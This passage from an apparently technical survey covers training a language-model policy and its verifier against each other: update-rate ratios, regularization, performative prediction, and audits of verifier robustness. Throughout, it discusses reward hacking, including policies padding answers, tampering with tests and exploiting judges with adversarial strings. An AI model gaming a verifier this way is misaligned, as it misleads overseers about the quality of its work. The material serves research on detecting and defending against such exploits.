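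Some games described in similar terms don't train a verifier. In Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, which Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause presented in 2026, both players are policies. The leader writes an answer, and the follower reads it and writes a refined version. Human preferences determine which answers are better, and the follower never scores the leader. The follower's best response is an improved answer, so an equilibrium doesn't show that a reward model can withstand optimization.

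## Update rates and regularization

A developer can influence which player leads, without changing either player's objective, by making one update more slowly. The faster player then has time to respond to each of the slower player's moves, so the slower player in effect commits first.

### Speed and the order of play

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies decision-makers, such as banks and email providers, that judge people who adapt to their rules. Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week. If the spam filter stays the same for months, the spammers do best to write whatever passes the current version. If the filter retrains every few hours, the spammers become the leaders, because most of their emails will meet a filter that has already adapted to that week's version. They then do better to choose emails that will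 make the retrained filter lenient.

Both sides can be better off when the side being evaluated leads. In one example, a decision-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise their predicted outcome. If the decision-maker leads, people shift by the full 2 units, which raises their prediction and the decision-maker's loss by 0.4 each (with the true coefficients scaled to length 1). If the people lead, they stop at 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker discount the features too heavily. Their prediction then rises by 0.5, and the decision-maker's loss rises by 0.25.

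This isn't a general argument for a fast verifier. In the exploit game where each check reduces the verifier's payoff, a developer who wants no cheating is better off if the verifier leads. The decision-maker in the regression example also sees the true outcomes at once, whereas a verifier may have to wait for people to label new outputs.

Zrnic and colleagues also assume that the slower player evaluates each move after the faster one has responded. An ordinary policy gradient instead treats the verifier as fixed. In a zero-sum game this makes no difference, because the steering term that Gauthier and colleagues derived contains the factor $\partial J/\partial\phi$, which is zero when the verifier has minimized $J$. In a general-sum game the factor usually isn't zero. A slow policy trained with an ordinary gradient then converges, if at all, to a point that satisfies the conditions for a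 Nash equilibrium. This is why Anil and colleagues' prover could learn the good protocol against a much faster verifier.

### Two time scales

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the two networks separate learning rates. With $\theta$ for the generator's parameters, $w$ for the discriminator's, and $h$ and $g$ for their noisy update directions, the rule is

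$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + a_n h, \qquad w_{n+1} = w_n + b_n g, \qquad \frac{a_n}{b_n} \to 0.$$

The generator eventually moves so slowly that the discriminator can stay close to its best response. Heusel and colleagues prove that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium if the discriminator would settle against any fixed generator and the generator would settle against a discriminator that always gives its best response. If both learn at the same rate, the available proofs show only that they keep returning to a region around the solution, and this region can be large.

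Separate learning rates also improved the images. For a standard GAN, the best distance from the real images' statistics fell from 21.4 to 12.5 on faces and from 70.4 to 57.5 on bedrooms, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In these runs, the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times higher than the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the theory, because a learning rate doesn't directly measure how much one network disturbs the other. The results are better evidence for tuning the two rates separately than for making the discriminator learn faster.

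A faster verifier also can't stop every cycle. Let the update ratio $k$ be the verifier's learning rate divided by the policy's. In the bilinear game $f = xy$, with very small steps, the eigenvalues are $\pm i\sqrt{k}$, so a larger $k$ only makes the players circle faster. If we subtract $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}y^2$ from $f$, which gives the verifier a definite best response, the eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{k\alpha}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{k^2\alpha^2}{4} - k}.$$

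With $\alpha = 0.2$, the distance from equilibrium decays at a rate of 0.1 when $k = 1$, 1 when $k = 10$ and 10 when $k = 100$. As $k$ increases past 100, the slower part of the motion decays more slowly, at a rate that approaches $1/\alpha$, or 5. A higher update ratio can therefore strengthen existing damping but can't create it.

### A finite ratio can be enough

Letting the ratio of the verifier's update rate to the policy's grow without limit is impractical, because the policy would almost stop learning. Fiez and Ratliff prove that a finite ratio is enough near a solution in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020). In a smooth zero-sum game, a point that meets some regularity conditions is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium, with the slower player as leader, if and only if it is stable for every ratio above some finite threshold.

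One of their examples contains this smaller game, in which the policy picks $x$ to minimize $f$ and the verifier picks $y$ to maximize it:

$$f(x,y) = -x^2 - 2xy - \tfrac12 y^2.$$

If the verifier stays at $y = 0$, the policy gains by moving away from $x = 0$ in either direction, much as it would by exploiting a fixed verifier. But the verifier's best response is $y = -2x$, which turns the objective into $x^2$, so the policy loses by moving once the verifier has responded. The point $(0,0)$ is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. With small steps,

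$$\dot{x} = 2x + 2y, \qquad \dot{y} = k(-2x - y).$$

The policy's updates push both players away from the equilibrium at a rate of 2, and the verifier's updates pull them back at a rate of $k$. The players converge to the equilibrium for any $k$ above 2, but spiral away from it if they update at equal speeds. A verifier that is only slightly too slow can therefore keep them from reaching a good solution.

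Training at equal speeds can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium of any kind. In Fiez and Ratliff's second example, equal speeds ($k = 1$) lead to a point where the verifier could improve immediately by moving away. That point becomes unstable when $k$ exceeds 2.

These results cover only behavior near a solution, and the threshold depends on the curvature of the game there, which nobody knows before a language-model run. A threshold of 2 in these examples therefore doesn't indicate the right value elsewhere. Fiez and Ratliff also trained GANs with a gradient penalty and found a trade-off between the strength of the penalty and the update ratio, so a developer has to tune the two together.

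### Too slow and too fast

By the time a slow verifier learns to reject an exploit, the policy may have switched to another. Heusel and colleagues describe the same problem in GANs, where an overly fast generator keeps driving the discriminator into new regions without using what the discriminator has learned.

The convergence theorems suggest updating the verifier faster, but they assume that it can find its true best response. A real verifier learns from a limited number of labels. Extra training steps on the same labels may make it overfit to the policy's latest outputs and stop detecting older exploits, while extra steps on new labels raise the labeling cost of the policy's progress. A faster verifier may also cause disengagement by rejecting everything the policy writes.

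A fixed ratio can therefore be too low early in a run and too high later. ARA and VARL avoid a fixed ratio by pausing the verifier's updates when it is ahead. Slowing the policy also has a drawback, because accuracy can take longer to peak, as it did when Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to stabilize debate.

### When repeated retraining settles

Suppose the developer repeatedly retrains the verifier fully and then trains the policy against it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which this process settles. The paper studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. For example, when a bank estimates that a borrower is high-risk, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A verifier's scores similarly change what the policy writes.

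Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of labelled outputs that results from training a policy against a verifier with parameters $\phi$. Retraining gives

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

A verifier that this step leaves unchanged is called stable. Three numbers determine whether retraining is sure to find one:

- $\varepsilon$ is the most that the distribution of outputs can move for each unit of change in the verifier's parameters.
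- $\gamma$ is the minimum upward curvature of the verifier's loss.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For example, suppose the verifier's only parameter $\phi$ is its estimate of the share of long answers that are padded. A higher estimate discourages padding more, so the true share after the policy retrains is $0.9 - \varepsilon\phi$. The verifier minimizes squared error, for which $\gamma/\beta = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a first estimate of 0, the successive estimates are 0.9, 0.45, 0.675 and 0.5625, and they converge to 0.6. With $\varepsilon = 1$, they alternate between 0.9 and 0 forever.

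Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition is missing. A policy that switches completely from one exploit to another when the verifier's parameters cross a threshold has no finite $\varepsilon$, which is why the best-response players in the exploit game cycle. Neural networks also generally lack the required curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, still lists the same conditions for the convergence guarantee.

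The number of labels needed can also be a serious obstacle. When the verifier learns from samples instead of the whole distribution, Perdomo and colleagues' bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be half as large, and the number of samples per round grows roughly as $(1/\delta)^m$, where $\delta$ is the target accuracy and $m$ the dimension of the data. In ten dimensions, halving $\delta$ multiplies the sample size by about 1,000.

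### Stable but bad

Retraining can settle at the worst possible point. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with a loss of $-\beta\phi z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\phi^2$, where the data always equal $\varepsilon\phi$. The loss on the data that the model itself produces is

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta\right)\phi^2.$$

Let $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, and let $\phi$ lie between $-1$ and 1. Retraining from $\phi = 1$ gives 0.8, then 0.64, and converges to 0. The loss rises from $-0.3$ to $-0.19$, then $-0.12$, and approaches its maximum of 0. It rises because each model, although the best fit to the data it trained on, changes the data for the worse.

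Even the verifier with the lowest loss may not be the one the developer wants, because that loss measures prediction error, not the quality of the policy's outputs. In the padding example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, retraining settles at an estimate of 0.6, and 60% of long answers are padded. An estimate of 0.575 gives the verifier its lowest squared error but slightly more padding, about 61%. A verifier that wrongly treated every long answer as padded would reduce padding to 40%.

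The condition suggests that the process can be steadied by giving the verifier's loss more curvature or by making the policy react less to the verifier. A penalty on the verifier's parameters adds curvature. In the padding example with $\varepsilon = 1$, adding $\phi^2$ to the loss stops the alternation, but the estimate settles at 0.3, which is half the true share of 0.6 at that point. In the same example, moving the verifier only halfway to its new best fit at each update also stops the alternation. This doesn't shift the solution as the penalty does, and the estimate settles at the correct value of 0.45.

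### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient and optimistic updates also leave the solution where it is. In the extragradient method, the players first take a trial step:

$$x' = x_t - s\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t), \qquad y' = y_t + s\nabla_y f(x_t,y_t).$$

They then return to where they were and take the real step, using the gradients from the trial position:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - s\nabla_x f(x',y'), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + s\nabla_y f(x',y').$$

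In the bilinear game, this gives $x_{t+1} = (1-s^2)x_t - s\,y_t$ and the matching equation for $y$. The extra term $-s^2 x_t$ works like a pull of strength $s$ towards the equilibrium. With $s = 0.1$, the squared distance falls to 37% of its starting value in 100 steps, while ordinary simultaneous updates raise it to 270%. The same reduction takes about 10,000 steps with $s = 0.01$, because the extra term is proportional to $s^2$.

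Each extragradient step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation. A language-model policy would also have to write new outputs at the trial position, and the verifier would have to score them. Optimistic updates avoid this by reusing the previous gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2s\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t) + s\nabla_x f(x_{t-1},y_{t-1}),$$

with the signs reversed for $y$. The cost is the memory for one more gradient. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that these updates bring the players themselves, and not just their average, close to equilibrium in bilinear games. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthens this to an exponential rate of convergence.

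Neither method makes a player a leader. Gidel and colleagues distinguish the trial step from unrolling, in which the generator simulates several discriminator updates to estimate how the discriminator will respond. Both methods can still end up in a cycle in the modified bilinear game of Hsieh and colleagues.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

A KL penalty makes the policy react less to the verifier. The policy maximizes

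$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and its best response, given earlier in another form, is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, this lowers $\varepsilon$. Raising or lowering an output's score shifts its log-odds by the change in score divided by $\tau$, so the policy no longer jumps from one exploit to another.

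In the exploit game where honest work earns 0.6, suppose the reference policy works honestly 98% of the time and uses each exploit 1% of the time. If the verifier checks only for A, exploit B earns 1, and a policy with no penalty always uses it. With a penalty, the policy uses B 97% of the time at $\tau = 0.05$, about 36% at $\tau = 0.1$, and 7% at $\tau = 0.2$.

The penalty holds back good new behavior just as much. If B were a better honest method instead of an exploit, the policy would still use it only 7% of the time at $\tau = 0.2$. The penalty works best when the reference policy rarely cheats and already does most of what the developer wants. It may not work at all against a flawed verifier. In Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, the policy kept tampering with its tests at every penalty strength they tried. The penalty also requires keeping a copy of the reference model in memory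 and running it on every output.

### Entropy and regularized Nash dynamics

An entropy bonus, $\tau\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many options. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. In the exploit game with a verifier that tosses a fair coin, a policy cheats 42% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 1% of the time at $\tau = 0.02$, even though honest work earns more. Some remaining cheating can be useful because it keeps both exploits in the verifier's training data, which limits forgetting.

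Any fixed penalty of this kind generally changes the equilibrium. Regularized Nash dynamics removes the distortion by repeatedly moving the reference. It is the learning method behind DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the program, which could compete with top human players. The method repeats three steps:

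1. It changes each player's reward $r$ to
$$r - \eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \eta\log\frac{\pi'(b)}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(b)},$$
where $a$ is the player's own action, $b$ and $\pi'$ are the opponent's action and strategy, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Each player pays for moving away from its reference and receives what the opponent pays, so the game stays zero-sum.
2. The players train until they settle in this modified game.
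3. Their new strategies become the references for the next round.

The bilinear game shows why moving the reference helps, if a simple pull of strength $\alpha$ replaces the logarithms. With a fixed reference, the players settle at

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

times the reference's distance from the true equilibrium. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 45%. If that point becomes the new reference, the next round ends at 20% of the original distance, and the one after that at 9%. A weaker pull gets closer in each round but takes longer to settle. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one round reaches 10% of the distance, but the players approach that point only a fifth as fast.

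The method's main drawback is that it requires this series of training rounds, each of which must nearly converge. It is also designed for two-player zero-sum games, and co-training often isn't one.

### Keeping online RLHF from collapsing

The clearest test of a stabilizer with a language model and a changing verifier is Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model were trained together. For each batch of 64 prompts, the policy wrote pairs of answers, and a larger reward model, standing in for human raters, chose between the answers in each pair. The policy's reward model then took one training step, and the policy took two.

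Such runs improved at first but "tanked" after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the fall. Both that and going back to an earlier version gave a worse policy than the fix Asghari and colleagues adopted.

They changed the policy's update slightly. Let $p$ be the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer answer $Y$ to the other answer, $Y'$. For a prompt $X$, the new update direction is

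$$\Delta\theta = \big(p - \tfrac12 + c\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

where the KL term is summed over the answer's tokens and $\beta$ sets its strength. The change is the small positive constant $c$, which they call an "affirmative nudge". If $p$ is 0.7, the original update gives the preferred answer a weight of 0.2 and the other answer $-0.2$. With $c = 0.05$, the weights become 0.25 and $-0.15$. The update therefore encourages good answers a little more than it discourages bad ones, at almost no extra cost.

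Asghari and colleagues don't explain why this works, so the following explanation is a guess. Adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change the average update if the answers were random samples from the policy. But the policy chose each token from its five most likely options, so the constant should shift probability towards those options and away from the many unlikely ones. Without it, lowering the probability of a rejected answer may move some of that probability to text the reward model has never scored.

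The KL term's reference $\bar\theta$ is a moving average of the policy's past parameters, so the term slows each change without tying the policy to its starting point. DeepNash and the method of Ackermann and colleagues use moving references in much the same way. Training with the original update collapsed despite this term, so a moving KL penalty alone wasn't enough to keep training stable.

The full system also chose the pairs of answers on which its reward model was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a policy trained conventionally on 200,000. The projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the final answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would also have looked better. Asghari and colleagues didn't test whether the trained reward model could withstand a new policy.

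### Stability without robustness

Researchers have also tried the game-theory methods on language models, but in a game where a policy plays against itself and a fixed source of preferences determines which of two answers wins. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reports higher win rates than several baselines after the same number of passes through the data. With noisy gradients, the method is guaranteed to converge only to within a distance that depends on the noise. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) uses optimistic updates, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) reports convergence to the equilibrium of the original game rather than a regularized one. These results show that the updates are practical for large models, but since no verifier is trained in these games, they don't show that the updates would stabilize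 a policy and a verifier trained against each other.

Most of the evidence from language-model co-training concerns KL penalties, lower learning rates, rules that pause the verifier, and Asghari and colleagues' nudge. These experiments measured whether the run stayed stable or the policy improved. None of them trained new attackers against verifiers from runs that differed only in whether they used the stabilizer, which would show whether it made the verifier more robust.

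There is little reason to expect stability alone to make a verifier hard to exploit. A stable verifier best fits the outputs of the policy it is paired with, and a KL penalty or a slow learning rate narrows the range of those outputs. The verifier may therefore be trained on fewer exploits than a later, less restricted policy would find. In the nine-round Go experiment, both sides improved steadily without cycling, but the final program was still easy to exploit.

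Slowing the race can still help indirectly by giving people time to label a new exploit before the policy depends on it. The verifier can become more robust if it learns from those labels and retains what it learns. Gradient penalties act on the verifier more directly, but the evidence that they stabilize training comes from work on images.

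## Measuring whether the verifier becomes robust

The scores a developer logs during co-training are poor evidence of robustness, because each player's score depends on its current opponent. As in the predator-prey experiments, a flat curve can mean that both sides are improving, cycling or stuck. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in GANs, whose loss curves oscillate because each network can undo the other's progress. A rising curve is also unreliable, because the proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls.

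### Exploitability and the duality gap

Exploitability is how much a fresh best-responding opponent can gain against a fixed strategy. In a zero-sum game, let $R(\pi,v)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ against verifier $v$, and $R^*$ the policy's reward at equilibrium. The verifier's exploitability is $\max_{\pi'} R(\pi',v) - R^*$, and the policy's is $R^* - \min_{v'} R(\pi,v')$. The duality gap is the sum of the two:

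$$\text{DG}(\pi,v) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi',v) - \min_{v'} R(\pi,v').$$

Because $R^*$ cancels, calculating the gap does not require knowing the equilibrium. The gap is never negative and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

In the game with two exploits where honest work earns 0.6, the policy's reward jumps between 1 and 0 while the players cycle. The gap is always 1, because a new policy could earn 1 and a new verifier could cut the current policy's reward to 0. When the policy is honest and the verifier drifts from checking for each exploit half the time to checking for A 70% of the time, the gap rises from 0 to 0.1. The policy's reward stays at 0.6, even though the verifier has become worse at catching the other exploit.

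Grnarova and colleagues estimated the gap for GANs trained to imitate clusters of points. It ended between 0.03 and 0.14 in stable runs and between 1.2 and 13 in unstable ones. When a GAN trained on handwritten digits settled into producing only one digit, the gap was flat but well above zero, so a developer has to look at its level as well as its trend.

The duality gap can also hide which player is doing badly. For one unregularized GAN trained on small photographs, the gap had a correlation of only 0.32 with a standard measure of image quality, while the part of the gap that evaluates the generator had a correlation of 0.88 with the same measure. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. Developers who co-train a policy and a verifier should therefore report the verifier's part of the gap separately.

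Even a gap of zero doesn't guarantee a robust verifier. At the equilibrium of the exploit game where honest work earns only 0.4, the gap is zero, yet half the exploits succeed. A more useful measure compares the proxy reward $r_v$ with the true reward $r^*$:

$$E(v) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_v(y) - r^*(y)\big].$$

In this example $E(v)$ is 0.5, because an exploit earns 0.5 on average and has no true value. The measure also applies to general-sum games, but it requires trusted labels.

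### What an attack can prove

Finding the best opponent exactly is impractical for neural networks. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing the exact gap is NP-hard, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Researchers instead train an opponent for a limited time. If the trained attacker is $\hat\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[r_v(y) - r^*(y)\big] \leq E(v),$$

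because the attacker can't do better than the best one. A successful attack therefore proves that the verifier is at least that exploitable, while a failed attack sets no upper limit.

Grnarova and colleagues trained each new opponent for a fixed number of steps, starting from the current one. They used separate data to train the GAN, find the new opponent and measure the gap, so that overfitting would not distort the estimate. For one badly collapsed GAN, the estimate rose from 10.0 after 500 steps to 12.3 after 2,000. The five GANs they compared kept the same ranking, so attacks with equal budgets may rank verifiers correctly even when they underestimate the gap for each one.

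Repeating a failed attack gives only limited evidence that the verifier is robust. If 20 independent runs of an attack all fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that each run has less than about a 14% chance of success. This bound doesn't apply to other attacks.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 verifiers for robots and finds three ways of validating them: comparing their judgments with fixed labels, measuring the performance of the policy they train, and searching for inputs they misjudge. A developer who trains a policy and a verifier against each other has to repeat such tests as both change, and also needs to test old policies against new verifiers, and old verifiers against new policies.

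### Accuracy as the policy changes

The simplest test is to collect trusted labels for outputs from each round's policy, keep them out of training, and measure how often the verifier agrees with them. The developer should report the verifier's errors on correct and wrong outputs separately.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions, its true negative rate (the share of wrong solutions rejected) fell from 0.68 for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to 0.17 for those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. This is the fall that Gupta and Joshi cite. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger model's wrong solutions didn't come from a harder set of problems.

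Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models can make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. The verifiers remained good at recognizing correct solutions, and were slightly better at it when a stronger model had written them.

Overall accuracy can rise despite such a fall in the true negative rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions, and that the weak policy is right 30% of the time and the strong one 90%. With the two true negative rates above, the verifier's overall accuracy rises from 76% to 87%, although the chance that it accepts a wrong solution rises from 32% to 83%.

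These were different models rather than successive rounds of one policy. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured how often a policy in training finds exploitable errors that a fixed audit would miss, but they cite a process reward model that became less accurate during reinforcement learning when it was not updated.

The labels also need to be independent of the policy and the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges made such strongly correlated errors that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In another study they cite, policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to fool the separate "gold" judge as well.

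### How a better policy can spoil the audit

Testing on the policy's latest outputs can mislead too. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study tasks with two requirements, where a verifier checks only one. For example, a program may have to give the right answer within a memory limit, while the verifier checks only memory use. The developer audits the verifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a program that meets both requirements above one that doesn't.

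Early in training, many failed programs use too much memory, and the verifier ranks them below the successes. Later, most failures stay within the limit but give wrong answers. A perfect memory checker can't separate these from the successes, and shouldn't. Let $q$ be the share of failures that meet the requirement being checked. Then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

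where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the AUC against failures of that requirement and $A_{\text{cross}}$ the AUC against the other failures. For a perfect checker these are 1 and 0.5, so its AUC is $1 - q/2$. On an engine-design task, a perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.515 as the policy improved, although the checker had not changed.

The same audit can give a worse verifier a higher score. On the engine task, once $q$ had reached 0.97, an imperfect feasibility checker scored 0.532 and the perfect one 0.515. The imperfect checker ranked feasibility failures slightly less well, but its scores also contained a little information about the other requirement.

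Acting on the audit can then damage the verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs that process heart recordings and had to stay within hardware limits. They simulated a rule that retrains the verifier on the latest outputs, labeled by overall success, whenever its AUC falls by at least 0.05. The rule triggered retraining in all four set-ups, even though every verifier was still perfect at its own task. Retraining lowered the average AUC for that task from 1.000 to 0.719, and the share of selected programs that broke a hardware limit rose from 14.8% to 17.9%. A share of about 15% was unavoidable because some sets of candidates contained no valid program.

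Even with labels for the right requirement, the AUC fell to 0.765 in one set-up because the improved policy produced too few examples of broken limits. Adding an equal number of outputs from the original policy kept the AUC at 1.000 in all four set-ups. This is direct evidence for keeping old failures in the verifier's training data, though the verifiers were small and nobody trained a policy against the retrained verifiers.

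The test set also needs those failures, with a separate score for each kind. Finding them among fresh outputs takes more labeling as the policy improves. At $q = 0.97$, a developer has to label about 33 failures to find one that the verifier should have caught.

### What an audit before training can predict

A fixed audit can work well for exploits that somebody anticipated, but it misses the rest. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each flawed verifier in their access-control task on generated explanations, some faithful, some incomplete, and some padded with irrelevant features. They measured the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations (selection error) and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average.

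The verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than guessing. The one that ignored unnecessary features had an error of 0.208 and scored explanations too high. The audit, combined with a short trial run to see how often the reward stopped varying, predicted how each training run would go wrong. It also correctly predicted that an LLM judge would not be hacked. The researchers had expected hacking because the judge's early scores looked too generous, but the audit showed that it ranked explanations well. A policy trained on the judge reached a true reward of 0.865, about the same as one trained on the exact reward.

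The audit was much worse at predicting how large the damage would be. For the first set of runs, the researchers fitted

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps that gave a learning signal. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. In a second implementation, the slopes were only 0.57 and 0.18. Over-generous verifiers were again more harmful, but the developer couldn't have used the first fit to forecast the second set of losses.

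The padded explanations in the audit were also examples of the exploit the policy later learned. On open-ended tasks, the developer can't list every exploit in advance, so the remaining tests use attackers that search for them.

### Fresh attackers against a frozen verifier

In this test, the developer freezes the verifier from each round and attacks it by training a new policy that took no part in the co-training. The developer uses trusted labels to identify high-scoring outputs that are wrong, and records how many steps, sampled outputs or GPU-hours the attacker needs to reach a set rate of successful exploits. OpenAI's researchers similarly counted their sneaky provers' training steps. The starting model, budget and definition of success have to be the same for every verifier.

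Some attackers should train on the proxy reward alone, to show what an ordinary policy would do. Others should train on the proxy reward minus the true reward, which makes them search for exploits directly. If only the second kind finds an exploit, the verifier still has a weakness, but an ordinary run may take much longer to reach it.

If exploiting the verifier takes increasing effort, it has become harder for this kind of attacker to exploit. But this can happen because the verifier rejects nearly everything, which leaves the attacker with no learning signal. The developer should therefore check that the verifier still accepts correct outputs, and start some attackers from policies that exploited its earlier versions. In Go, the adversary that built on all previous rounds was much more effective at high search than those trained separately.

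Gupta and Joshi describe LLM judges that resisted known attacks after training but remained vulnerable to new ones. Researchers had found short strings that made a judge approve wrong answers, and they trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted outputs fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight of the collapses seen earlier. But when the researchers repeated their search against the hardened judges, they found new strings that got wrong answers accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

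The tests should also use different kinds of attackers. Another verifier in the survey, a process reward model, resisted gradient-guided attacks, but a policy learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning. Stronger attackers matter for the same reason. In the hacker-fixer studies, attackers' success depended heavily on whether they could read the checker's code. Each new kind of attacker that fails makes it more plausible that the defence is general, though the developer can never test every kind.

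### Every policy against every verifier

A developer can apply Cliff and Miller's test for cycling to co-training by saving the policy and verifier from each round and testing every policy against every verifier. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) did this with GANs, matching a model against past and future versions of itself. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that one of these tournaments used 20 saved versions of the generator and discriminator from a single run, and that the win rates tracked training progress about as well as a classifier trained on the same kind of images.

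The table below uses invented numbers. Each entry is the percentage of the policy's outputs that are wrong but that the verifier accepts. In each round the policy trains first, and the verifier then trains on the policy's outputs, so policy 2 trained against verifier 1, and policy 3 against verifier 2.

| | Progress: verifier 1 | Progress: verifier 2 | Progress: verifier 3 | Cycling: verifier 1 | Cycling: verifier 2 | Cycling: verifier 3 |
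|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 60 | 10 | 6 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Policy 3 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

During training, the developer sees only the matches between current opponents. The two runs have identical training curves, in which the rate rises from 10% to 60% when policy 2 trains, falls back to 10% when verifier 2 trains, and then rises to 60% and falls to 10% again.

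The other matches distinguish the runs. Under steady progress, verifier 2 wrongly accepts only 6% of policy 1's outputs, and verifier 3 does even better against both old policies. In the cycling run, verifier 2 no longer reliably detects policy 1's exploit and accepts it 60% of the time. Policy 3 has returned to that exploit, so it does no better against verifier 1 than policy 1 did. In a stalled run, all three policies would have similar results, and so would all three verifiers.

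The highest number in a verifier's column is a lower bound on how often a policy can exploit it. Grnarova and colleagues similarly used saved opponents to estimate the duality gap with less compute, and found that including later opponents worked better than using earlier ones alone. The newest verifier is hard to judge because no policy has yet trained against it. In the progress run, this is verifier 3, whose highest rate is 10%, compared with 70% for verifier 1.

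A fresh attacker tests whether the verifier has become more robust to new exploits. If it reached 60% against all three verifiers, the run would have made steady progress against its own past exploits but none against new ones. The nine-round Go experiment had a similar result.

Each output needs only one trusted label, because whether it is correct doesn't depend on which verifier scores it. With 20 rounds and 200 outputs from each policy, the developer needs 4,000 labels for 80,000 verifier scores. Widely spaced rounds can miss a short cycle, and a run shorter than one full cycle can look like progress. The developer should keep the whole table of results rather than reduce it to one skill rating for each policy and verifier, since strategies that beat one another in a circle can all have the same rating.

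### What would count as convergence

The strongest evidence that co-training has converged on a robust reward would be a frozen verifier that meets all of these conditions:

- Its error rates on trusted labels stay low for policies from every round and from other training runs.
- It rejects the exploits from all earlier rounds and still accepts correct outputs.
- Fresh attackers of several kinds gain almost no proxy reward beyond the true reward, even with more computing power than the original policy used. Larger budgets make little difference.
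- A new policy trained on its score keeps gaining true reward as its proxy reward rises.
- Repeating the whole co-training run with other random seeds gives the same result.

A verifier that passes would be robust only to attackers like those tested, up to the largest budget tried. If attacks take longer each round but always succeed in the end, the verifier is improving but hasn't converged. It may still be good enough for a training run much shorter than the quickest successful attack.

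The studies that come closest have each run some of these tests.

| Study | Tests it ran | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prover-verifier game | New attackers with three different rewards, with steps to success | All attackers were the same kind of model |
| Adv-RM | The same attack repeated after each hardening, and ordinary policies trained on the result | No other kind of attack on the hardened models |
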